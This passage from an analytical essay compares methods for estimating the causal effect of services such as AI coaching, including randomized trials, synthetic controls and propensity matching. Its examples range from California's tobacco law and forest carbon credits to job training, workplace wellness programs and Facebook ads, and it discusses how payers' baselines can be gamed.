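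Researchers can isolate the effect of a single feature by comparing chatbots with and without it. The trial in *Tailored to you* gave 992 people five days of relationship advice from chatbots that either did or did not use personal information about them. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it changed mainly with repeated use. If researchers had only compared people before and after using the personalized version, they would have wrongly credited most of that change to personalization.

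Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI in which every group used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. One group talked about personal matters, another about impersonal ones, and a third about anything they liked. The researchers asked beforehand and afterwards whom people would choose to talk to about a personal issue:

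| Conversations | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

After adjusting for people's initial preferences, the odds of choosing AI were about three times as high in the personal group as in the impersonal one (2.1 to 4.4 times). This is good evidence that personal conversations change people's preferences, but it doesn't show whether a month of ChatGPT leaves anyone better off than a month without it. The analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers excluded hundreds of participants for missing daily tasks or using the chatbot too little, so the results describe people who stuck to the program.

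### Compared with human help

Shi and colleagues also ran two short experiments in which people described an emotional experience in a five-minute text conversation with either an AI or a human stranger. Participants said which they preferred, and the researchers then assigned them a partner at random. Across the 944 people in the final analysis, the AI got clearly better ratings than the human only from those who had preferred an AI. According to an automated rating, the AI's messages were no more empathetic in those conversations, so the difference was probably in how people received them.

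This makes it harder to use trials to set payments. A trial that assigns an AI coach to people who would never have chosen one may understate its effect on actual customers. A trial could avoid this by recruiting only people who want the coach and withholding it from some of them, but the result would then apply only to people who want one. Shi's participants were also rating a conversation with a stranger, and a good therapist or a sister would be a much tougher comparison.

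Some trials in education compare AI more directly with human help. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a trial by Kestin and colleagues in which physics undergraduates learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from active-learning classes, at least when tested right away. Because the comparison was with good teaching, this result is more impressive than the same advantage over no teaching.

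### The controls side by side

The studies of mood and well-being are easier to compare in standard deviations:

| Control group | Study | Advantage of the AI group | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Van Swearingen and colleagues, 4 weeks | 0.14 to 0.26, before and after | Excluded |
| Surveys only | Menzel and colleagues, 7 days | 0.70 | 33% |
| Surveys only | Menzel and colleagues, about a month | 0.26 | 32% |
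| Waiting list | *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, 6 weeks | 0.33 | About 28% |
| Word games | Guingrich and Graziano, 3 weeks | No significant difference | 15% |
| Hobby chat with the same AI | Luettgau and colleagues, 2–3 weeks | −0.02 | About 5% |

The AI gets less credit as the control group gets more help, but we can't attribute all of this to the controls, because the studies also differ in their participants, products and outcomes. The breakup chatbot, for instance, may have done so well in the first week because it targeted one specific kind of distress and the researchers measured exactly that.

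A trial with two control groups can measure an AI system's effect against two baselines. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on math problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Those with ChatGPT's hints had a learning gain of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without any. ChatGPT therefore gets credit for about 15 percentage points if the alternative is no help, but its credit is too small to distinguish from zero if the alternative is the tutors' hints.

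### After the AI is taken away

Trials in education can also test whether people keep an improvement once the AI is gone. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. Over four 90-minute sessions, one group practiced math with a chatbot much like ChatGPT and another with a version that gave hints and withheld answers. The control group had only textbooks and notes. Everyone then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports the results:

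| | Practice problems solved, compared with control | Test score without AI, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | No better |

According to Bastani and colleagues, students used the first chatbot, the ordinary one, as a "crutch". A school that paid for correct practice problems would have rewarded that chatbot despite the harm it did. It would have paid more for the second chatbot, which did not measurably help students solve problems on their own.

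Students did better in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, where 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, some with AI and some without. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 0.28 standard deviations higher (roughly 0.04 to 0.52). A week later the difference was 0.21 (roughly −0.02 to 0.44), so a lasting gain is likely but not certain. The paper also pools 14 earlier studies and finds an average gain of 0.19 (0.08 to 0.29).

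The most likely reason the results differ is how students used the AI. Most of the undergraduates who used it asked for explanations. The few who had it write for them submitted much better essays in the first session, but that advantage was gone a week later, when they worked without AI. This evidence is only suggestive because students chose how to use the AI, but the paper also lists six experiments that steered learners toward using AI as a tutor. In four of them, the steering raised later test scores. It would therefore be a mistake to apply one estimate of the effect of AI tutoring to every product.

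The undergraduates also guessed how much AI affected their scores. Those who had gone without it thought it would have raised their scores by 25.5 percentage points on average. Those who had been allowed to use it thought it had raised theirs by 3.0 points, close to the 3.9 measured a week later. Experience seems to have made the guesses more accurate, at least for a simple test. A payer who relied on the control group's guesses would have credited the AI with more than six times its measured effect.

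### Later effects and other helpers

None of the well-being trials tracked people for more than about two months, although a coaching contract might last a year. Early effects may fade, as in the breakup trial, where about half of the effect disappeared in roughly four weeks. Effects could also grow, for example if a coach helps someone find a better job, and these trials would miss that too. AI models are also replaced quickly. The Turkish students used GPT-4 in 2023, and the British trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Companies now sell much stronger models, which may help people more or may just be better at keeping them talking.

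The trials also provide little evidence about participants' other helpers. They estimate an average removal credit across people who have a therapist and a close family and people who have neither, and the AI may matter much more to one of those groups. Because none of these trials also randomized access to a therapist or a caseworker, they can't supply the missing combinations that a funder would need to calculate Shapley values.

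An AI system can also affect how much other people help. In the 28-day trial, the share of people who said they would take a personal issue to a human fell by 10 percentage points after a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT. They may not act on this preference, but if they do, friends and relatives will have fewer chances to help, and the harm may not appear until long after a six-week trial has ended.

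AI can also influence people through those who help them. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a draft study of AI use by 193 teachers, with more than 2,800 students, at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, thinks teachers may have used AI to produce homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own, and that the resulting material isn't good enough. A caseworker who drafts advice with AI could affect a client in the same way, and researchers testing the client's own AI coach would count the effect as ordinary human help.

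## Synthetic controls and matched comparison groups

Most people who use an AI coach sign up on their own, outside any trial, so analysts who want to estimate how much it helped have to find a comparison group afterwards among people who didn't sign up. They can match users with similar non-users, or they can build a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of non-users whose past outcomes resemble those of one user (or, more often, one city or state). Both methods are usually better than comparing users with their own past, because they remove changes that affect everyone, such as the end of winter. But neither can rule out that the people who signed up were about to change anyway.

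### Matching on a propensity score

When analysts match on many characteristics at once, few users have an exact match among non-users. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics, for example, make over a million combinations. Analysts therefore often match on a single number, the propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with given characteristics would use the service. They compare users with non-users who have about the same score, then average the differences. The social impact bond at Peterborough prison in England used a group matched this way to set its payments.

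If the matching works, users and non-users with the same score will have similar recorded characteristics. They can still differ in anything the records leave out, such as a breakup last week.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, applied the method to people who wrote on Reddit about using the chatbot Replika. The propensity score drew on a year of each person's earlier posts, including how often they posted, the words they used and how often they sounded lonely or depressed. After matching, 1,984 Replika users remained. Software then estimated how many of each person's posts showed signs of distress, and the team compared Replika users with three other groups:

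| Comparison group | Loneliness | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of ChatGPT and similar chatbots | +91% | +6% | +2% (not significant) |
| Users of voice assistants | +106% | −5% (not significant) | −20% |
| People who didn't post about AI | +63% | +15% | +10% (not significant) |

Replika users sounded lonelier than all three groups, but whether they sounded more or less anxious depends on the comparison.

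Even the loneliness result is hard to credit to Replika. Some of the users the team interviewed had first tried an AI companion during a lonely period, and a loss in the final week would barely change an average over the previous year. The team also compared changes over time, which removes lasting differences between the groups but not new ones. Yuan and colleagues warn against applying the results to individuals. They also call randomization impractical and unethical for such products, although Guingrich and Graziano's trial randomly assigned people to use Replika.

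### How a synthetic control works

Places are even harder to match than people, because there are so few of them. No other state is much like California. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, therefore compare it with a mix of states. The analyst starts with a donor pool of untreated places and gives each donor j a weight wⱼ. No weight can be negative, and the weights must sum to one. A computer searches for the weights that make the mix most like the treated place before the treatment began. The estimated effect at a later time t is the treated place's outcome minus the same mix of the donors' outcomes:

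effect at t = Y₁ₜ − Σ wⱼYⱼₜ

The rules on weights keep the counterfactual within the range of the donors' observed outcomes. If the treated place is more extreme than every donor, no weighted mix of donors will match it, and Abadie and colleagues advise against using the method.

A good fit is a reason to trust the comparison if each place has lasting traits, some of them unmeasured, whose influence changes over time in the same way everywhere. A mix of places that tracks California through many years of such changes probably has about the same traits on average, so it should keep tracking what California would have done. Abadie and colleagues prove that under these assumptions the bias shrinks toward zero as the number of past periods grows.

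"Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies" uses as its main example Proposition 99, a 1988 California law that raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. It draws on 19 years of earlier sales figures. It excludes the District of Columbia and 11 states that had started large tobacco programs or sharply raised cigarette taxes, which leaves 38 donor states. The best mix of these, called the synthetic control, was about 33% Utah, 23% Nevada, 20% Montana, 16% Colorado and 7% Connecticut. In 1988 Californians bought 90.1 packs of cigarettes per person, compared with 91.6 for the synthetic control and an average of 114.2 for the 38 states.

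After 1988, cigarette sales fell much faster in California than in the synthetic control. By 2000 the gap was about 26 packs per person per year. California's health department reports that consumption more than halved by 1999, so the law gets credit for roughly half of the fall. A baseline based only on California's own past would have credited the law with the entire fall.

To see whether chance could produce such a gap, Abadie and colleagues ran a placebo test. They pretended in turn that each of the 38 donor states had passed the law, and built a synthetic control for it. Some states fit badly even before 1988. For example, no mix of other states could match New Hampshire, which had the highest sales. To account for poor fits, they divided each state's average squared gap after 1988 by its average squared gap before. California's ratio was about 130, the largest of the 39. If the law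 had no effect, a state picked at random from the 39 would have the largest ratio only 2.6% of the time (1/39). California wasn't picked at random, so the test shows how unusual its gap is but isn't quite an ordinary significance test.

### The same method with one person

Now suppose the treated unit is a single user of an AI coach, with three monthly well-being scores from before the coaching and one from after it. Three people without a coach are available as donors:

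| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 40 | 42 | 41 | 55 |
| Donor P | 36 | 38 | 37 | 47 |
| Donor Q | 48 | 50 | 49 | 53 |
| Donor R | 40 | 42 | 41 | 43 |

A weighted average of two thirds P and one third Q gives 40, 42 and 41, which exactly matches the user's three earlier scores. The same average gives 49 afterwards, while the user scored 55, so the estimated effect is 6 points. But R alone matches the earlier scores equally well, and using R as the counterfactual gives an estimated effect of 12 points. The simple before-and-after change, measured from the average of the three earlier scores, is 14 points.

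With all three donors in the pool, any blend of R and the P–Q mix also fits exactly, so the data are consistent with any effect from 6 to 12. Abadie (2021) explains that this can happen whenever the treated unit lies within the range of the donors, and describes a fix that favors donors who individually resemble the treated unit. Here the fix would select R and give an effect of 12. This is sensible because averaging very different people can mislead if their scores don't move in simple proportion to their traits. But the estimate then depends entirely on R's single later score, which something unrelated, such as the flu, may have affected.

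A placebo test gives a further reason for doubt. If we treat R as the person who started coaching and use P and Q as donors, the mix predicts a score of 49. R actually scored 43, so the estimated effect is −6 for somebody who had no coach, as large as the 6 points estimated for the user. With only three donors, even the most striking result would have a placebo probability of 1 in 4. Getting down to 1 in 20 takes at least 19 donors.

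### Why cities are easier than people

An individual's scores are noisy. If each person's monthly score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5 points, the gap between the user and the P–Q mix will have a standard deviation of about 6 points, even if the weights are right and the coach has no effect. With averages over 10,000 people in each of three cities, the standard deviation of the gap would be about 0.06 points.

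With cities, the drawback is that most people won't use the coach. If 5% of residents use it and each gains 2 points, the city's average rises by 0.1 points. A survey of 1,000 residents would be far too small to detect that.

Individuals also tend to have short records. California had 19 years of sales figures, while someone who signs up for coaching may have a few weeks of questionnaires. Abadie warns that with so few past periods, a mix can fit perfectly by luck and then fail to predict anything. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026) notes that researchers have used the method thousands of times, but that surprisingly few studies evaluate it with limited histories and an unknown process behind the data.

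The most serious problem is that people start services at turning points. Someone may sign up for a coach because they have just left a bad marriage or decided to stop drinking, and either change might improve their life without coaching. A donor with the same scores probably made no such change that week. The method's model assumes stable traits, which is a much better assumption for Utah than for a person in the week they decide to get help. Averaging over a whole city helps because only a few residents are at a turning point in any given month, and the donor cities will have roughly as many.

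### Providers who start together and donors who use AI

If the user had started seeing a therapist in the same month the coaching began, the 6 points would be the combined effect of both, and no choice of weights could separate them. If therapy had started six months later, the gap before that date would be due to the coaching alone. After that date, nobody could distinguish the effect of therapy from a delayed effect of the coaching.

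An analyst could separate the coach's removal credit from the effect of therapy by using a comparison group of donors who started therapy that month without a coach. Such donors may be hard to find, and probably none would also have a debt adviser and a newly supportive sister.

Donors also disappear as a service spreads. Abadie and colleagues ended their study in 2000 partly because many states were adopting anti-smoking measures around then. An earlier analysis that kept such states in the comparison estimated the law's effect in 1997 at about 14 packs, compared with 24 using the synthetic control. Abadie and colleagues think including those states explains part of the difference.

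If donors use other chatbots, the coach's estimated effect shrinks, as it does in a randomized holdout. The few people who use no AI might be a poor match for everyone else. Contamination can also inflate an estimate. If the user starts confiding in the coach instead of phoning a friend who is a donor, and the friend becomes lonelier as a result, the counterfactual falls.

Statisticians have proposed ways to find contaminated donors. *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* (2024) forecasts each donor's later outcomes from pre-treatment data and drops donors that stray from the forecast. But a donor can also stray for other reasons, such as a new job. *A robust regression approach to synthetic control with interference* (2024) instead fits the pattern most donors share and treats donors that depart from it as outliers. This suits cases where a few donors are badly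 contaminated, but if most donors start using AI, the shared pattern will include its effect.

### Pooling users and allowing a gap

Averaging the estimated effect over many users removes much of the noise. With 1,000 users, a random error of 6 points per person shrinks to about 0.2 if the errors are independent, which they won't be if the same few donors appear in everyone's mix. The bias from turning points, like regression to the mean, doesn't shrink with more users.

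The analyst can build a separate synthetic control for each user or one for the whole group. *Correlated Synthetic Controls* (2025) illustrates the trade-off with workers in Miami after a wave of immigration. Separate controls give an estimate for each worker, but when histories are short and there are many donors, they overfit by matching random noise. A single control for the average worker is steadier, but it gives a very low earner the same counterfactual as a very high earner.

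Much recent work looks for a compromise. *ClusterSC* (Rho, Tang and colleagues, 2025) sorts donors into groups that behave alike, then builds each person's control from only the relevant group. This consistently beat the classic method in tests on artificial and real data. *Efficiently Learning Synthetic Control Models for High-dimensional Disaggregated Data* (2025) estimates the weights for all treated units together, which saves computing time. *Heterogeneous Policy Effects in Comparative Case Studies with Treated-Unit Microdata* (2026) uses individual records from a single treated place to study how the effect differs among its people, which would suit a city that gave every resident a coach. These methods make better use of the data, but none can recover unrecorded life events.

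Synthetic difference-in-differences, another refinement, lets the mix differ from the user in level as long as the two move in parallel, and subtracts the constant gap between them. This helps with users whose scores are lower than any donor's. The method also gives more weight to the most informative past months.

In the example, all three donors move exactly in parallel with the user, so any of them would now fit alone, with an implied effect of 4 for P, 10 for Q and 12 for R. The method spreads the weights as evenly as the fit allows, which gives each donor a third of the weight and an estimated effect of 8.7. This single estimate depends on assuming that people at different levels would have improved by the same amount. Regression to the mean makes that assumption doubtful if some of them are in a slump.

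### Searching for a favorable result

A company that earns $100 per point would earn $600 if the comparison were the mix of P and Q, and $1,200 if it were R. The company could plausibly defend choosing R, because R fits the past perfectly.

The company can also keep the same donors and vary the specification, the set of choices about what the mix must match. Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2018), in *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls*, measured how much this raises the chance of a false positive. They simulated 20 units with 12 past periods and no treatment effect, and tried seven common specifications, including one that matched every past outcome and one that matched only their average. A single specification gives a false positive 5% of the time, but at least one of the seven did so about 14% of the time. That figure would have been 30% if the specifications had been unrelated, so their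 results overlap, but the company still has plenty of room to pick a favorable one.

Even with 400 past periods, the chance was around 13 or 14%, mainly because of two specifications that used only the average or three selected outcomes. Requiring a good fit did not reliably lower it. Tests with real US wage and employment data gave similar results, and in some cases with 12 past periods the chance was as high as 26%. Ferman and colleagues varied only what the mix had to match, so an analyst who could also choose the donors would have even more specifications to try.

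They then reanalyzed published studies with 14 specifications. For the effect of oil and gas discoveries on Ecuador's economy, all 14 fit the past well and two found a significant effect, so a researcher could have reported one of those two without mentioning the other 12. The original study used neither. The results for California's tobacco law depended less on the specification. Every specification with a good fit gave an effect of similar size, although the placebo probability ranged from 2.6% to 7.7%.

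### Recruiting at a low point and lowering the baseline

A company can bias the comparison before any analyst sees the data. Suppose a client usually scores about 50 but scores 40, 42 and 41 during a bad winter. Donor R, who has scored in the low 40s for years, matches those three scores exactly. In the spring, the client recovers to 50 while R reaches 43. The coach's estimated effect is then 7 points, even if it did nothing.

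The company can exploit this simply by advertising to people who have just been through a breakup or lost a job. With two years of earlier scores, the payer would see the problem, because R would no longer fit. If those scores don't exist, the payer can look for donors who asked for help elsewhere in the same month.

The company can also lower the recorded scores directly, for instance by telling applicants that people with low scores get three months free. If that takes 4 points off each of the user's earlier scores, they become 36, 38 and 37, and P alone fits perfectly. The counterfactual falls from 49 to 47, and the estimated effect rises from 6 to 8. A before-and-after measure would have risen by the full 4 points, so the synthetic control halves the gain from cheating in this case. It also limits how far the company can go, because if the scores fell below P's, no mix would fit and the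 analyst would notice. As in a trial, an independent evaluator should collect the scores.

### Forest carbon credits

Forest carbon markets have for years used a payment rule with similar weaknesses. A conservation project earns credits for the deforestation it prevents, calculated as the forest loss forecast without the project minus the actual loss. The forecast is the baseline, and a higher one gives the project more credits to sell. Credits for avoided deforestation make up nearly a quarter of the voluntary carbon market, according to *Demystifying voluntary carbon credits* (West, 2025).

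*Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (Thales West and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) compared 26 project sites in six countries with synthetic controls built from areas without a project. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed. About 94% of the credits did not represent real reductions, according to Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023). For example, a project might forecast the loss of 1,000 hectares, lose 300, and sell credits for the other 700. If similar forest without a project lost the equivalent of 340 hectares, the project saved only 40.

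The industry and several scientists objected. Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, argued that West's team had chosen unsuitable data, producing poorly matched and unstable counterfactuals, and had made calculation errors that biased the study against the projects. They submitted the rebuttal to *Science* and urged the journal to retract the study or have it heavily revised, according to Ecosystem Marketplace's *Calls to retract paper claiming forest carbon credits are worthless* (2023). Verra, which certifies many of the credits, complained that the study ignored social and economic causes of deforestation. A critique on Verra's website, *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)*, adds that Verra had 93 registered projects and that the study left out two of its own 26 projects.

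Permian Global's *Response to West et al. (2023)*, by staff of a company that develops forest projects, makes perhaps the best point, which is that the study never showed synthetic controls to be more accurate than the projects' own methods. Analysts could compare the two methods by backdating, a check that Abadie recommends. They would pretend that each project had started several years early and see which method better predicted forest loss between that date and the real start.

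Many of the critics have a stake in the outcome. Several of Mitchard's co-authors work for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and Verra was defending its own rules. They may still be right about the data, and the 94% figure could well change with different satellite maps or donors. But errors in the study would not show that the projects' forecasts were right. The projects had a financial interest in high forecasts, and the study found that their forecasts were much too high.

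A coaching company could do the same by writing into its contract that clients like these usually get 5 points worse over six months. It would then earn $500 for each client whose score didn't change.

### Fixing the comparison in advance

An analyst can calculate the weights of a synthetic control without seeing any later outcomes. Abadie therefore suggests that researchers register and publish the weights in advance, as they do with the analysis plan for a trial. Ferman and colleagues point out that this is often impossible because the later outcomes already exist when a study begins. A payer enrolling new clients can avoid this problem by having each client's weights fixed when the client signs up, before anyone knows how the donors will do.

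Registration alone would not stop a company from choosing slow improvers as donors. It may know, for instance, that people with a long-term illness rarely gain much in six months, and propose a pool full of them. The payer has the opposite incentive, to choose donors who are about to recover. The analyst who picks the pool should therefore not depend on either party for future work.

That analyst should also report every reasonable version. *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* (2025), a set of guidelines for economists, recommends showing how much each donor contributes. The checklist in *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026) covers whether researchers trimmed the donor pool beforehand and whether the result holds with other predictors and estimators. Ferman and colleagues recommend dropping specifications that use only a few past outcomes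 and combining the rest into one test. For Ecuador, the combined test gave a probability of 31%, so the two significant results were weak evidence.

For the user in the example, an honest report would put the effect between 6 and 12 points and add that a placebo test found a 6-point effect in someone who had no coach. If a contract has to set a price, payment could be based on the lowest estimate among the registered versions. The company would then gain nothing by adding a favorable donor pool to the list, though it would have a reason to argue for a shorter one.

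## Programs measured both with and without a randomized control

Analysts who compare people with a matched group or with their own past usually can't check how far off their estimates are, because nobody has run a randomized trial of the same program. For a few programs, researchers have done both, and the gap between the two estimates shows the error in the weaker one. That error is often as large as the claimed effect, although under some conditions it nearly disappears.

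### Frequent hospital patients in Camden

The Camden Coalition, a group of health care providers in one of the poorest cities in New Jersey, looks after people who keep returning to hospital. After a patient goes home, a team of nurses, social workers and health workers visits them, goes with them to doctors' appointments, and helps them manage their medication and apply for benefits. The program became nationally known, and versions of it spread to other cities with federal money. At the time, the published evidence for it consisted of a before-and-after analysis of 36 patients and a matched comparison involving 149 participants elsewhere.

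Finkelstein and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 hospital patients to the program or to usual care. The program required patients to have had at least one other hospital stay in the previous six months. In the six months after discharge, 62.3% of the program's patients were readmitted. Against an own-past baseline, the share hospitalized therefore fell from 100% to about 62%, or 38 percentage points. But 61.7% of the control group were also readmitted. After adjusting for small differences between the groups, the study estimated that the program increased readmissions by 0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 6-point decrease to a 7.6-point increase. Even at the most favorable end of that interval, the program deserves credit for only 6 of the 38 points.

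The eligibility rule guaranteed most of this fall, since nobody's chance of a hospital stay can rise above 100%. Against an earlier baseline, the same patients seem to have got much worse, as their chance of a hospital stay was 29 percentage points higher in the six months after enrollment than it had been 12 to 18 months before enrollment. A provider paid for improvement over its patients' own past would prefer the later baseline.

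The team did reach its patients, making an average of 7.6 home visits to each. The program also raised enrollment in food assistance by about 5 percentage points, a gain also mentioned in the Camden Coalition's own account of the study, *Randomized controlled trial*. Several randomized trials of similar programs have found lower costs or fewer hospital stays, while others have found no effect, according to *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, a later analysis of the Camden data.

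### Wellness at the University of Illinois

A comparison with other people can fail just as badly if those people chose not to take part. In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2020) tested a program that combined health screening, an online health questionnaire and activities such as fitness classes. They recruited 4,834 university employees and offered the program to 3,300 of them, chosen at random. Of those 3,300, 56% completed the screening and questionnaire.

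The three economists then estimated the first-year effect on participants in two ways. One used the random offer. The other ignored the control group and compared participants with employees who had turned the offer down, adjusting for a rich set of personal characteristics:

| Outcome | Participants compared with non-participants | Randomized estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | $104 less | $52 more |
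| Visits to campus gyms | 2.2 more | 0.8 more |
| Took part in a local running event | 2.4 points more likely | 1.1 points less likely |

None of the randomized estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. The spending estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about $64 less to $169 more, but even the 99% interval excludes a saving of $104.

The apparent saving probably existed before the program did. In the year before it began, participants' medical spending was already $1,384 lower than non-participants', or about $115 a month, and they went to the gym more. But selection didn't make the program look better on every measure, because participants had also been more likely to take sick leave.

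The $104 figure is consistent with earlier studies that compared participants with non-participants, so those studies may well contain the same error. The trial's confidence intervals rule out 84% of 112 earlier estimates for medical spending and absence from work. Selection isn't the whole explanation for the optimistic literature, because the estimates ruled out include 21 of the 22 that came from randomized trials. Jones and colleagues also suspect publication bias, because studies without a significant result seem to be only a third as likely to be published as those that find significant savings.

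A second trial, at the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club, had similar results. J-PAL's *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs on health*, a summary by a research network that promotes randomized trials, reports that employees offered the program said they exercised more and managed their weight more actively. After 18 months they were no healthier and their health care cost no less.

### LaLonde's test on job training

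The classic example is the National Supported Work program of the 1970s, which gave up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects, including former prisoners, former drug users and mothers on welfare. A lottery decided who got in. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde replaced the randomized control group with people from two national surveys and checked whether the standard statistical methods of the time could reproduce the trial's result.

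Imbens and Xu (2024) reprint the results in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. The figures below are estimated effects on annual earnings in 1982 dollars. PSID and CPS are the two surveys.

| Method | Men, PSID | Men, CPS | Women, PSID | Women, CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | $886 | $886 | $851 | $851 |
| Simple difference from survey members | −$15,578 | −$8,870 | −$3,357 | −$3,363 |
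| Difference in earnings growth | $425 | $1,714 | $3,097 | $3,578 |
| Adjusted for earlier earnings and all other recorded traits | −$1,228 | −$805 | $1,664 | $536 |

The simple difference in earnings is implausible as a measure of the program's effect because men in the surveys had been earning $14,000 to $19,000 a year, while the trainees had been earning about $3,000. Comparing growth in earnings removes that gap, but the resulting estimate for women is about four times the program's real effect. Adjusting for all the recorded variables makes the training look harmful to men. LaLonde found that tests of how well the models fit the data were little help in choosing between them.

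On the same figures, an own-past baseline would have overstated the program's effect. The trained men's annual earnings rose by about $2,910 between 1975 and 1978, but those of the men who lost the lottery rose by $2,063, so about 71% of the trainees' gain would have happened without the program. The usual reason is what labor economists call Ashenfelter's dip. People tend to enter training just after their earnings have fallen, and their earnings then partly recover through regression to the mean.

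In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They kept only the men whose 1974 earnings were known and compared them with survey members who had similar propensity scores. Their estimates came close to the trial's estimate of $1,794 for those men. But their success depended on the sample. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025), which tests a newer method on the same trainees, describes how Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd later tried matching on three versions of the data. With LaLonde's original men, Smith and Todd found mostly negative effects, as Imbens and Xu do with modern methods.

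Imbens and Xu also ran ten methods, including several based on machine learning, on Dehejia and Wahba's men. Once they had dropped people who had no close counterpart in the other group, the methods gave largely similar estimates. With the CPS as the comparison group, those estimates were also close to the trial's. With the PSID, every estimate was negative, while the trial's estimate for the same men was $306, though the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain that gap. Similar estimates from different methods are therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

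As a placebo test, Imbens and Xu used each method to estimate the training's effect on 1975 earnings, which it couldn't have changed because it hadn't happened yet. Every method that used survey members showed a large loss. Failing this test doesn't prove that the main estimates are wrong, since the main analysis adjusts for 1975 earnings, but the close match with the CPS now seems at least partly due to luck.

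Even that match holds only on average. Across different kinds of trainee, the estimated effects range from −$236 to $3,817 in the trial data and from −$5,667 to $7,102 in the CPS comparison. A funder using the CPS might have set the total payment about right, but would have made large errors in deciding which clients had benefited.

### Advertising on Facebook

LaLonde's surveys recorded only a handful of facts about each person, which might explain his results. For *Close Enough?* (2022), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer had over 5,000 facts about each user in 663 advertising trials that ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. The median trial had about 7.3 million users.

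Each trial randomly kept some users from seeing the ads. For the weaker comparison, the team set those users aside and compared people who had seen an ad with people who were eligible but hadn't. They tried propensity-score matching and a machine-learning method that predicts both who will see the ad and who will buy. The table shows the median lift, which is the increase in an outcome as a percentage of what it would have been without the ads:

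| Outcome | Randomized trial | Machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Machine learning and matching usually gave more accurate estimates than a raw comparison of people who had and hadn't seen the ad, but they were still far off. Among trials that found a significant effect, the machine-learning estimate differed significantly from the trial's in 75% of cases, and the matching estimate did in 91%.

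An advertiser couldn't fix this by dividing every estimate by five, because the errors vary too much. In the 10% of trials where ads raised purchases and similar outcomes by around 4%, a quarter of the machine-learning estimates were below −62% and another quarter were above 41%.

Gordon and colleagues think the errors come more from the data than from the models. Facebook's software shows each ad to people it expects to respond, using details of each ad auction that the company typically doesn't keep. The methods did better for ads aimed at new customers than for ads aimed at people who had probably dealt with the advertiser before. They also did better when few people would have bought without the ad and when more of the eligible users hadn't seen it, but the errors were large even in these cases.

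### When the weaker comparison comes close

Comparisons without randomization have reproduced trial results fairly well in three situations. In the simplest, a fixed cutoff decides who gets help. Suppose a health service gives the AI coach to everyone who scores below 45 on the well-being questionnaire. Clients who score 44 are nearly the same as those who score 45, so a jump in later outcomes at the cutoff is good evidence of an effect. This method is called regression discontinuity, and in three studies that checked it against a trial, the two gave similar results. It measures the effect only for people near the cutoff and needs a larger sample than a trial does. It would also fail if the coach's company told applicants how to score below the cutoff.

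Whole groups from the same area can also make good comparisons if their past results are similar. PROGRESA, a Mexican welfare program for poor families, ran a randomized trial across villages. Researchers compared its control group with families in other villages that qualified for the program but hadn't received it yet. Among teenagers, 48% of the control group and 51% of the comparison group were in school, a difference that chance could explain. In both groups, 12% of children worked for pay. An evaluation of an AI coach could similarly compare all clients of clinics that offer it with all clients of nearby clinics that don't, so that no individual's decision to sign up affects the result.

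In the third situation, researchers know why people ended up in the program and have measured those reasons. In richer Mexican villages, which didn't qualify for PROGRESA, 58% of poor teenagers were in school, compared with 48% in the control group. Adjusting for the facts the program used to decide eligibility removed this gap entirely, whereas adjusting only for routine facts such as age, sex and household size removed little of it.

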